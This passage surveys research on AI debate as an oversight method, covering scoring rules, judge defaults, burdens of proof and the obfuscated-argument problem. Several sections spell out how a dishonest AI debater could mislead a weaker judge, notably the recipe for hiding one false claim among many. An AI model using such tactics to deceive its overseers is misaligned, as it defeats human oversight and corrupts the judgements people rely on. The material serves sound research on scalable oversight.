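Demski also worried about how a losing debater would behave. A debater with no honest reply left is sure to lose by conceding, but might win by saying something misleading just before the debate stops. Shah pointed out that if Alice answers first and tells the truth, Bob would be the one to do this. As long as Alice's true answer still wins, people can use her answers and disregard what Bob says.

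Demski proposed a different way of scoring to discourage lying at every turn. The judge assesses each statement as soon as a debater makes it, assuming that nobody will defeat it. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive defeater, the opponent loses 2, and conceding earns no points.

In his example, a user finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob replies that the user may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so Bob gains 1 point and Alice loses 2. Alice then says that a friend would take the kitten, and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. Now she gains 1 point and Bob loses 2. Bob concedes, and both finish on −1. If he had conceded right after Alice's suggestion, both would have finished on zero.

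The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might end before the other debater can expose a lie. Suppose Bob has a misleading defeater that Alice will certainly expose if the debate continues, but there is a 10% chance that the debate ends first. If the penalty is 1 point, he gains 1 point now and has a 90% chance of losing 1 later, for an average gain of 0.1. With a penalty of 2 points, he loses 0.8 on average, so he does better to concede.

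Shah objected that the same penalty can silence an honest Bob. If Alice opens with a lie and Bob exposes it, he gains 1 point. But if Alice then finds a misleading reply that convinces the judge, he loses 2. Ignoring the chance that the debate ends first, exposing the lie raises Bob's expected score only if Alice's chance of finding and using such a reply is below 50%. Otherwise Bob concedes and her lie stands. Demski called this "really bad" and described the 50% requirement as a high bar. Bob's concession wouldn't reveal the lie, because under this scoring he also concedes at once when Alice has told the truth.

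The game is no longer zero-sum, since each successful defeater takes more from one debater than it gives to the other. Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued against non-zero-sum rewards, in a passage that Demski quotes. Suppose pointing out a real flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will still point out the flaw if confusion means a draw, but is better off saying nothing if confusion means that both debaters lose. Irving and colleagues consider a zero-sum alternative, in which the judge gives Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob gets the negative of that score. A desperate move that might win but usually makes things worse would then lower a debater's average score, but the judge would have to provide more information than the name of a winner.

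Demski eventually conceded that he had little argument for non-zero-sum scoring. He had introduced it to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but if such a debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule. Shah, who had tried to derive weak factored cognition from Demski's assumption about defeaters, agreed that it doesn't seem to follow.

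### What Plato had for lunch

Demski's counterexample to that derivation was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose he had fish, and no evidence of this survives.

"Fish" is true, but Alice can't support it. Bob can object that she has given no reason to believe it, and she has no rebuttal. His objection is a good one, so Demski's assumption that bad arguments have defeaters doesn't apply to it. The true answer can therefore lose even if the assumption holds at every level of the debate.

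Shah replied that by a correct answer he meant the one we would want the AI systems to give if we knew everything they know. The systems don't know what Plato ate either, so the correct answer is that the question can't be answered with the information available, or perhaps a guess based on the usual diet of ancient Greeks. If Bob disputes this, Alice can challenge him to give a better answer, and he will fail.

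Debaters may also know things that they can't show the judge. Shah set aside questions such as how someone experiences the colour red. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that the debaters have seen but can't reveal. "Heads" and "tails" are then equally easy to assert, so debate is useless. Barnes and colleagues met a milder version of the problem when they tried a question about the surprising behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation. Barnes and colleagues decided to avoid such questions, because they don't expect debate to work when a debater has evidence that something happens but can't explain why.

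### Admitting ignorance

When Alice can't defend the true answer to the question, she may still be able to defend the claim that the debate can't settle it. That claim is also a true opening answer, and she will choose it if it has a better chance of winning than her best lie.

Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without this condition, Alice could give the same safe reply to every question. In the vacation example, she might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, even one that the judge cannot compare with it.

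A board game provides a more precise example. Suppose the question is who wins from a certain position with best play, the debate allows 100 moves, and the losing side can hold out for longer than that. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve. The debaters then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If he doesn't, Alice has justified her answer. So Alice can win by admitting ignorance, even though neither debater could have proved within 100 moves who wins the game.

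Few questions have such a clear test, and the judge has to decide how much justification to demand. If the judge demands too little, the best strategy may be to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, which would make debate useless. People would notice if Alice always pleaded ignorance. They would be less likely to notice that she had answered confidently when she should have admitted ignorance, if Bob couldn't win by pointing this out.

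## What the judge assumes about statements nobody challenges

When Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie below 16, the judge checks only one number. In the earlier example, Bob disputes Alice's count for 8 to 15, so nobody examines her claim that there are four primes from 0 to 7. The judge still has to treat that claim as right or wrong. A judge who believed only what they had checked could never accept the true total of 6, even after an honest debate. Under the rules, the judge therefore assumes that any count Bob doesn't dispute is correct.

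Every debate that follows a single line of argument needs a judge default, a conclusion for the judge to draw about statements that nobody has challenged or settled. Sometimes the right default is clear. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel and cannot lie about it. If Alice says that a pixel is green and it isn't, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, the judge can take this as an admission that she is right, because Bob wants to win and had an easy way to expose her.

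Debates in ordinary language rarely offer such an easy test. A judge instructed to reward "the most useful true thing" still doesn't know what to conclude about statements they can't check. Demski (2020) looks for a rule for such statements in *How should AI debate be judged?*. He imagines a judge who wants the sum of a long list but can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters are supposed to split the list as Alice splits her count of primes, and argue over the subtotals. Whether they have any reason to do this depends on how the judge picks the winner.

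### Voting for the likelier answer

The most natural rule is to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true at the end of the debate. Demski would like this rule to work but thinks it gives debaters poor incentives. One reason is that exposing an error may not change which answer seems more likely. When the judge finds that 15 isn't prime, Alice has made a false claim, but there could still be seven primes below 16 if she had missed one elsewhere. Under the prime-counting rules she loses anyway, which doesn't harm an honest debater because supporting the right total never requires a false claim. But a judge who votes for the more likely answer has to work out what one mistake implies about the total.

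*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. One language model plays both debaters, solving a maths problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob, and a weaker model decides whether Alice wins. The judge goes by whether her final answer is correct, so Bob shouldn't win by exposing a faulty step if the answer is right. In one debate, Bob urged the judge to look closely at a derivative Alice had calculated, without identifying an error. Alice replied that the calculation was standard. The judge checked her result, found it correct and ruled for her.

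That judge could check much of the mathematics directly, but Demski's judge can't add up the list, so the verdict depends on how much they trust the debaters. If they trust neither, they have only unsupported subtotals and a few small sums they have checked, which isn't enough to estimate the total. If they trust Alice, they believe her total whatever Bob says. Demski allows that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but wants to see an argument for it.

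### Treating unrefuted statements as established

By convention, judges of competitive debates let an argument stand if nobody answers it, and reject it if a rebuttal goes unanswered. AI judges sometimes receive similar instructions. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) prompts its judge to note any "dropped arguments", meaning claims that the other side never responded to.

This convention would let the prime-counting judge accept Alice's unchallenged count. But Demski calls it a terrible rule because it rewards whoever speaks last. If Bob speaks last, he can raise a bad objection to a true answer, and the objection stands because Alice has no turn left to reply.

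Competitive debate has its own remedy, which a former debater describes in *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026. In American policy debate, each side sets out its arguments in long opening speeches. Debaters can't introduce new arguments in their closing speeches, and judges ignore any that appear there. The post recommends considering such rules for AI debate, citing experiments in which AI critics learned to save their most damaging criticism for the final turn.

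Ethan Elasky, another former debater, who now works on AI debate, replies in the comments that the theory deals with argument trees far too large to set out in an opening speech. When Alice counts the primes below 2<sup>100</sup>, for example, she can't list every subtotal at the start and has to supply new ones as Bob disputes earlier ones. Elasky suggests a milder rule for free-text debates, under which a debater may introduce a late argument only in response to something new. This rule would allow Alice's subtotals, since each one answers Bob's latest challenge, but not a last-minute objection to her opening statement.

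In competitive debate, debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues also drop this rule. Bob can win by exposing one flaw, so he may leave Alice's other arguments unanswered because he found a weaker one to attack, not because he accepts them. But if his challenge fails, the judge has some reason to believe everything he passed over, because an optimal Bob would have attacked the weakest point.

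### Punishing the first falsehood

In the vacation example, Alice loses if she abandons Alaska for Hawaii. This suggested to Demski a stricter rule, under which the first debater to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is, perhaps after hearing the other debater's arguments. If neither debater says anything false, the judge votes for the more likely answer.

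This rule is hard to apply when Alice combines several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case, because Bob can easily find fault with each piece. Irving and colleagues suggest that she state how confident she is in each, so that Bob can attack only those she has overstated. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) adds that judges can't always settle whether a debater has lied.

Demski first thought the rule would encourage honesty, but changed his mind after imagining a debate about a list too long to add up in the time available. Alice says the sum is 92. Bob asks her to support this, and she replies that she has no incentive to. Bob says the sum is 91, with 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second. Alice calls him a liar but won't say where he went wrong. She explains that the judge trusts her more because first speakers are usually honest, so she will win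 as long as she says nothing Bob can refute. Bob protests that the judge can't tell who is right unless Alice breaks her total down. She answers that the rules don't require her to, and she wins.

Demski doesn't say which total is correct, but Alice could have opened with any number and won in the same way. Offering subtotals would only give Bob more statements to attack, because the judge wouldn't count them in her favour. The debate is complete, since her true answer wins, but her false answers would win too, so it isn't sound.

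The prime-counting debate avoids this because its rules require Alice to split her count whenever Bob disputes it, and they give her credit for the subtotals he doesn't dispute. Demski's third rule doesn't require a split or give such credit.

### A default that depends on the remaining length

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, proposed a different default in an answer to Demski's post. If the debate has no time left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If there are *N* + 1 steps left and neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended all of their statements in a debate of length *N*.

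Suppose the list is 12, 9, 17, 12, 8, 14, 5, 14, which adds up to 91. Alice says 92, giving 51 for the first four numbers and 41 for the last four. Her first subtotal is too high by one. If Bob challenges it, she has to split it between the first two pairs, perhaps as 21 and 30. Bob then challenges the 30, and the judge adds 17 and 12 and gets 29.

Bob needs two challenges to expose the error. If he has two left and doesn't challenge the 51, Christiano's rule is that the judge should assume Alice could have defended it if Bob had challenged it and had one challenge left. She could have done so only if it were true, so the judge can rely on it. If Bob has only one challenge left, his silence is much weaker evidence that the 51 is true. If he had used that challenge on the 51, the debate would have ended with the judge guessing the sum of four numbers.

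Each doubling of the list requires one more challenge. Christiano hopes that judges can build up in this way from claims they can check to stronger conclusions as debates get longer. But he says it is "basically the open research question" what judges can infer when two conflicting answers are both defensible at a given length. He also notes that even when the debaters are well trained, their silence shows only that neither expects to gain much from a challenge.

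Demski objected that this wasn't yet a full judging rule, because it covered only debates where nobody challenges anything. He asked what the judge should do about challenged statements and what would count as defending one. He also suspected that Christiano was proposing something like the high-school convention, and he still couldn't see why the debaters would justify their claims.

Christiano replied that if one debater justifies an answer, and the other neither justifies theirs nor challenges the justification, the first should win. Under this rule, in the debate over 92 and 91, Bob's subtotals of 50 and 41 count in his favour unless Alice challenges one of them. If the sum is 91 and both subtotals are right, her challenge will lead to a small sum on which Bob is also right, and she will lose. If the sum is 92, at least one of his subtotals must be wrong, and she can win by challenging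 it. So if the debate is long enough, the winner depends on the true sum.

For challenged statements, Christiano referred Demski to the rules in the writeup by Barnes and colleagues. Under those rules, each round is about an objection raised in the previous round, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. The judge applies a default only when the debaters stop disagreeing or run out of rounds. Christiano said a newer version of the rules, unpublished at the time, would return to the original claim afterwards and eventually penalise a debater who had said something untenable about it.

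Demski also worried that a dishonest debater could argue in a circle too long for the debate to expose. Christiano answered that when no time is left, the judge shouldn't accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge should be unsure of Y and Z, and therefore of X. A circular argument would then gain a debater little, but so would a sound argument that is too deep for the debate, so the judge would have to fall back on their own opinion of the answers.

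Christiano's default also requires the judge to know how much time is left. His debaters know too, which Demski thought was a mistake because they could safely say something indefensible on the last turn. He preferred debates that end at random, with the same expected time remaining at every turn, so that the debaters always expect to have to defend what they say. Christiano's default instead gives last-minute statements little weight.

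### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told the judges in their experiments to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misleading. If the judge finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied, the other must be honest and should win. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can treat it as true, because the honest debater accepts it. Barnes and colleagues think it can be much easier to look for evidence of a lie than to weigh the overall strength of two arguments.

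The assumption could also help when the judge already believes Alice's false answer. Irving and colleagues point out that Bob's refutation may then depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A judge who followed the instruction would accept those premises too. However, people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

The judge reads in the instructions that *exactly* one debater is trying to be helpful and truthful. This was true in the experiments, where one debater defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. If debaters choose their own answers, both may be honest, and the judge would wrongly assume that one of them is not.

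The instructions also cover debates that end because the debaters have conceded every objection. Judges should then assume that they would probably have accepted each of those objections if it had been debated, and would probably have rejected any obvious objection that nobody raised. Barnes and colleagues are "pretty sure" this is wrong, because a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, including many weak ones.

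The honest debater may concede even a weak objection. Suppose an objection would succeed 20% of the time if the debaters argued over it. Whoever wins that argument wins the whole debate, so the honest debater has an 80% chance of winning if it contests the objection. If conceding would give it an 85% chance, it concedes. The judge then assumes that the objection is probably valid, although it would have failed 80% of the time if contested.

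The 85% depends on how much weight the judge gives a conceded objection, and that weight should depend on when debaters choose to concede. Barnes and colleagues describe this circularity but don't resolve it. Their default assumption also has to cover arguments too big for either debater to understand. At the time, they assumed an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw, and a dishonest debater could exploit this with an obfuscated argument.

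### Verdicts between two liars

If both debaters are lying, the assumption that one is honest is false, and the judge may reach absurd verdicts. Barnes and colleagues argue that these verdicts don't affect optimal play. In their view, optimal play is honest as long as the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

The value of an opening answer is Alice's chance of winning with it against Bob's best reply. Suppose a true answer beats every lie more than half the time, whether the honest debater speaks first or second. If Alice opens with a lie, Bob can answer truthfully and win more than half the time, so every false opening is worth less than one half. If Bob could do even better with a lie of his own, Alice's lie would be worth even less.

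If Alice opens with the truth and Bob lies, she wins more than half the time. If Bob instead gives the same true answer, her chance of winning depends on the tie rule. The table gives invented chances of Alice winning when a tie gives each debater one half.

| Alice's opening | Bob tells the truth | Bob tells lie A | Bob tells lie B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | **0.50** |
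| Lie A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 | **0.40** |
| Lie B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.05** |

Lie A almost always beats lie B, but this doesn't help Alice because Bob won't answer lie A with lie B. The truth would still be her best opening if any other pair of numbers replaced 0.95 and 0.05. Barnes and colleagues are therefore right about the opening answer if their condition holds in both speaking orders and the tie rule is suitable.

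In this example, a tie has to give Alice more than 0.40, which is the most she can get by lying to a truthful Bob. If a tie gave her less, Bob would copy her whether she told the truth or told lie A, and the two openings would be worth the same. If he won every tie, all her openings would be worth nothing. If a question has several true answers, at least one of them also has to do well enough against all the others.

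The truth can win more than half the time on average over the two speaking orders without giving Alice a reason to prefer it. Suppose it beats lies 75% of the time when the honest debater speaks first but only 45% when the honest debater speaks second, for an average of 60%. A true opening is worth one half to Alice, because Bob's best reply is to copy it. If she opens with a lie, Bob wins only 45% of the time with the truth, so he does better to copy the lie, which is also worth one half. Alice then has a reason to prefer the truth only if, for each lie she could tell, Bob has a different lie that the judge would pick over hers more than half the time. In the rules that Barnes and colleagues used, both debaters make their arguments at the same time, which removes the difference between speaking first and second.

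### A judge who expects the first answer to be true

Alice won with 92 because the judge trusted first speakers. If debate works, this trust is reasonable, because Alice can choose the best answer, and if Bob then has to give a different one, it will usually be worse.

But the judge's trust can remove Alice's reason to be honest. Suppose the judge has learned that 99% of first answers are true. Alice lies, and Bob produces evidence that is 20 times as likely when a first answer is false as when it is true. The odds in her favour fall from 99:1 to 99:20, so the judge still gives her answer an 83% chance of being true and votes for her. This evidence would change the verdict only if more than one in 21 first answers were false. Demski concludes that when judges vote for the likelier answer, perfect honesty is not a stable equilibrium.

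Christiano expects the judge's beliefs and verdicts to agree in the end. If debate works, the better answer wins at equilibrium, and a judge who knows this will also believe the winning answer. But he regards this agreement as a consequence of debate working, not as part of the argument that it works. At equilibrium Alice tells the truth, so both ways of judging favour her. They could still give different verdicts if she lied, and her incentive to be honest depends on the verdict in that case. To preserve that incentive, the judge has to be willing to rule against her when Bob exposes an error, even if her answer still seems more likely to be true.

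Demski also suggests hiding from the judge which debater answered first. If the judge then starts with even odds, the same evidence gives Bob's answer a 95% chance of being the true one, and Alice loses. But the debaters may argue about who went first. Alice could say that Bob's answer looks like one chosen after seeing hers, and the judge would be right to take this seriously.

She could make a stronger case if she had access to Bob's internal computations, which might show that he had seen her answer before choosing his own. Irving and colleagues suggest giving debaters access to each other's computations because it would make intentional lies easy to discover.

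Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, responded with a design that uses four AI systems. Two of them see a coin flip that makes one the proponent and the other the opponent, and each then gives an answer. The other two argue over the answers. They can inspect each other but not the systems that answered, so they can't prove which answer came from the proponent. The judge gives each answer a probability of being correct. A higher probability for the proponent's answer raises the proponent's reward and lowers the opponent's.

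Kosoy originally assumed that debates were about yes/no questions, with one debater assigned to each side. The judge would then have no reason to expect the first speaker to be right. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his concern. But the debaters would not choose their answers, so they would have no incentive to open with a true one.

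## Who must show the flaw when neither side can find it

Bob's silence about a claim supports it only if he would probably have noticed a mistake in it. In the debate about primes he would have, because he knows the true count for every range. But two debaters can both know that an answer is false without either knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). They report that a dishonest debater can often construct such an argument, and that they have no fix.

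The result then depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who loses when neither side has shown or ruled out an alleged flaw.

### RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A primality test can quickly show that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

Suppose Alice opens with the false answer that RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factors. She picks a number X and claims that no such factor lies below X and that none lies above it. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. Bob answers that the number does have smaller factors. He cites a primality test and supports it with a proof in two steps. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right when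 it identifies a number as composite.

Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false. But if he could reliably tell which one, he could do the same on smaller and smaller ranges until he had factored the number. Alice is splitting the range as she did when she counted primes, but this time Bob doesn't know which half to dispute. At most two of the smallest ranges contain a factor, so if he guesses, he will almost certainly end up at a range where her claim is true.

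Alice can also copy Bob's complaint and say that his proof must contain a mistake, though she doesn't know where. The judge then has two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is wrong somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if it comes from Bob's proof, and almost always correct if it comes from Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat a debate. The proof behind the primality test is fairly short. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that finding a mistake in it would obviously be much easier than finding the factors, so Alice's failure to find one is some evidence that the proof has none. They worry more about debates where the true and false arguments look alike.

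Letting Bob inspect Alice's computations wouldn't help him here, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), a reader asked about flaws that Alice knows about but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide these if the two systems are similar and Bob can see her thoughts or her context.

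### Hiding one false claim among a million

Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend. She chooses a statement A that both debaters consider as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A implies F

Claims 1 and 2 together imply F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. So exactly one claim is false, and neither debater knows which.

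Alice can split each claim again using two more uncertain statements, B and C. She supports A with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". She supports "A implies F" with "C implies (A implies F)" and "(C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)". Exactly one of these four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

| If A is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
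| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |

Alice supports A with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". Both are true whenever A is, so her true claims get only true support. If she used the simpler pair "B" and "B implies A" when A was true and B false, she would be supporting a true claim with a false one and giving Bob a second flaw to find.

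Alice can keep splitting claims this way, and each round doubles their number while leaving exactly one false. After *k* rounds there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> claims, so a random check finds the false one with probability 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>, or about one in a million when *k* = 20. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says her opponent "can do no better than random guessing". Alice doesn't have to write out a million claims, because the debate follows a single path and she states only two in each round.

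Bob does know how the claims are related. He can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is, claim 2 is certainly false. Barnes and Christiano changed their rules to let debaters express this, making each answer conditional on the opponent's earlier ones. But Bob still can't tell the judge which claim to check.

### Three burdens of proof

Suppose Alice supports her opening answer with 2<sup>*k*</sup> claims. All of them are true if the answer is true, and exactly one is false if the answer is false. Bob says there is a flaw but cannot locate it. The judge checks one claim at random and makes no mistake. If that claim is false, Bob wins. Otherwise, the side with the burden of proof loses.

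| Rule when the check finds no flaw | Chance that a true opening wins | Chance that a false opening wins | False opening when *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless a flaw is shown | 1 | 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup> | 0.999999 |
| Reject unless every step is checked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | ½ | ½ (1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>) | 0.4999995 |

Under the first rule, Bob must show the flaw, as in the prime-counting debate. The true opening still has the higher value, so a perfect optimiser would choose it. But its lead is only about one in a million, and almost any other advantage for the lie would outweigh that. For example, suppose the judge wrongly rejects one in 1,000 of the claims supporting the true answer. Suppose also that Alice can support the false answer with claims that are easier to judge, and the judge wrongly rejects only one in 2,000 of the true claims among them. The lie then wins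 about 99.95% of the time and the truth about 99.9%.

The second rule puts the burden on Alice. This stops her from winning with an obfuscated argument, but also from winning with a true answer whose argument is too long for the judge to check in full. So she has a reason to open with a true answer only if at least one true answer has an argument short enough to check completely.

Under this rule debate is sound but not complete. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which the next section describes, has a similar limitation. It rejects some true answers because their arguments can't be distinguished from false ones.

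The third rule treats an unresolved debate as a draw. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that forced draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because debate would be unusable if it always ended in a draw. In the table, the coin flip also halves the truth's already tiny advantage.

No other burden of proof can do better. If the true and false arguments otherwise look the same, the judge sees a difference only when the check hits the false claim. So no rule for reaching a verdict can give the truth a lead of more than 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>. More checks would help, but with *k* = 20 the judge would need more than 500,000 of them for an even chance of finding the flaw.

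### The physics debates

The judges in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates were online workers who had answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem, so the debate questions would still be hard for them. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could make an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics question they were studying.

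They published examples about melting icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of smaller questions whose answers are together supposed to imply the wrong answer to the top question. They saw no easy way to find the mistake without checking every question in the tree. At each early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. One reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had spread doubt evenly over the components, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

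Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build these arguments in ordinary language. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false conclusion easy to defend.

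A judge can't rely on length, or on how many separate claims have to be true at once, to recognise such arguments, because honest arguments can look the same. In one honest argument, the tree already had about 30 questions when it was less than half complete. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of the tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. The honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 questions and had reached the bottom in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one particular question, because the debater hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotes were available to support the answer.

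A mismatch between an argument and the debater's reasons for believing the answer doesn't distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones either. An honest debater who solved the puzzle by intuition has to justify the intuition to the judge or construct a longer argument without it, so the argument may not match the debater's original reasons.

These trees are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown that debaters can do this. They had written some such arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at it with practice. A reader asked whether other physics experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The trees also came from debates with a strict format. In free-flowing debates the tactic was less clearly useful, because a dishonest debater could already be ambiguous,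 change the subject or misinterpret the opponent.

### Debaters with limited computing power

This is consistent with Theorem 1, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob could factor RSA-2048, or work out whether A, B and C are true, and then follow the path to the one false claim, so Alice's false opening would be worth zero. When Bob's computing power is limited, the value of her opening depends on the best reply he can find, which is a guess if her argument is obfuscated.

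Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. Researchers hoped that AI systems would have clever ways of representing a problem and could expand only the parts the judge needed to see. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how this was supposed to save work. In an invented example, an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and each step can be expanded into 1,000 steps that they can. Writing out the whole argument takes a million steps. If Bob can point to the faulty step, Alice has to expand only that one, and the debate takes about 2,000 steps.

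The saving disappears if Bob can't tell which step is faulty. Alice can fill her argument with questions that neither debater can answer and answer them all confidently, with only one answer wrong. Bob then has to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of finding the error, which brings the debate back to a million steps.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier hope was "overly optimistic". In their comparison with complexity theory, debaters who can solve only problems in P let the judge trust only conclusions in MA. MA is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof of reasonable length that a fast checker can verify, possibly using random numbers. Most researchers expect MA to be much smaller than PSPACE, the class that Theorem 1 covers.

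A reader of their report suggested having each debater write out a complete argument at the start, so that the other could quote from it and point to any unsupported sentence. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, so it has the same limit. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky notes that Barnes still thought early practical versions of debate might look like this.

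A long argument can also be trustworthy if it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. In the earlier example about published papers, a dishonest Alice must misdescribe at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Twenty random checks would miss all of these only about 0.3% of the time, however many papers there are. So Barnes and Christiano think debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough that a few random checks would expose a lie.

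They believe that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in a claim but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, and trust them because they have worked before.

AI systems could have the same difficulty. Barnes gave Filan the example of a system that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge either half. But an efficient system wouldn't store how well the rule did on each piece of data, so neither debater would know which half to examine. An honest answer can therefore lead to the same impasse as an obfuscated lie.

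### Would anyone have found the flaw?

An honest debater could try to break the impasse by arguing about how easy a flaw would be to find. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's argument contains a flaw. If Bob would find such a flaw 95% of the time but hasn't found one, the chance falls to about 5%. If he would find it only one time in a million, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%. So a true answer can regain its advantage if Alice convinces the judge that Bob would have found any flaw in her argument.

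Barnes and Christiano define the obfuscated arguments problem as arising only when the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent should have found a flaw. The honest debater may fail to do so because the claim is false, or because they don't know whether it is true. Mathematicians, for example, have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. The honest debater may also be right for reasons that are hard to explain.

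A reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. According to the reply, this is "the obvious next step" but runs into the same difficulty. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems might distrust an approach because it feels as though it will get messy, and a layperson has little way to check that feeling. An opponent's suspicion of an argument likewise helps only if the opponent can explain the reason for it to the judge.

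*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing Alice instead. In the RSA example, Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims that a range contains no factor when it does, Bob can prove it wrong, because he knows the factors. The test works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows, and Alice can't distinguish them from questions that would come up in a real debate.

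The post gives a case where Bob can't do this. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. If the question is whether some input produces a particular kind of rare output, making up even one example with a known solution is hard. The test is easy again if Bob can choose the output himself, since he can pick an input first and compute its output.

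Alice's copy could also say it doesn't know. This would count against her only if Bob's question was about as hard as the ones in her argument. A reply in the comments says that some way to establish this is needed, but that the post's writers didn't know how to formalise it usefully.

In 2025, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes still listed this among the main hopes for solving the problem. She wanted a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. They would know which part of a primality test's proof was flawed, because their mathematical concepts let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right, but they wouldn't know which range contained a factor. Such a protocol would let the judge trust some honest arguments that are both long and fragile.

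### How common are obfuscated arguments?

The problem would matter less if these arguments were rare in practice, which Barnes also considers possible. In the same comment she says it is "definitely plausible" that her recipe fails for most claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. One reason, given in a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that an obfuscated argument has to spread its one error over many places that all look equally likely to contain it. This is easy with factors, but most lies might contradict something the debaters know long before the error is spread that widely.

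The reply also describes a weaker form of obfuscation that is likely to be common. If someone asks for the best plan, Alice may offer the best one she has found while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually win such a debate with more time or computing power, so people can test Alice's answer by giving him more and seeing whether the result changes. This test doesn't work for factoring, where even a lot of extra effort may turn up nothing.

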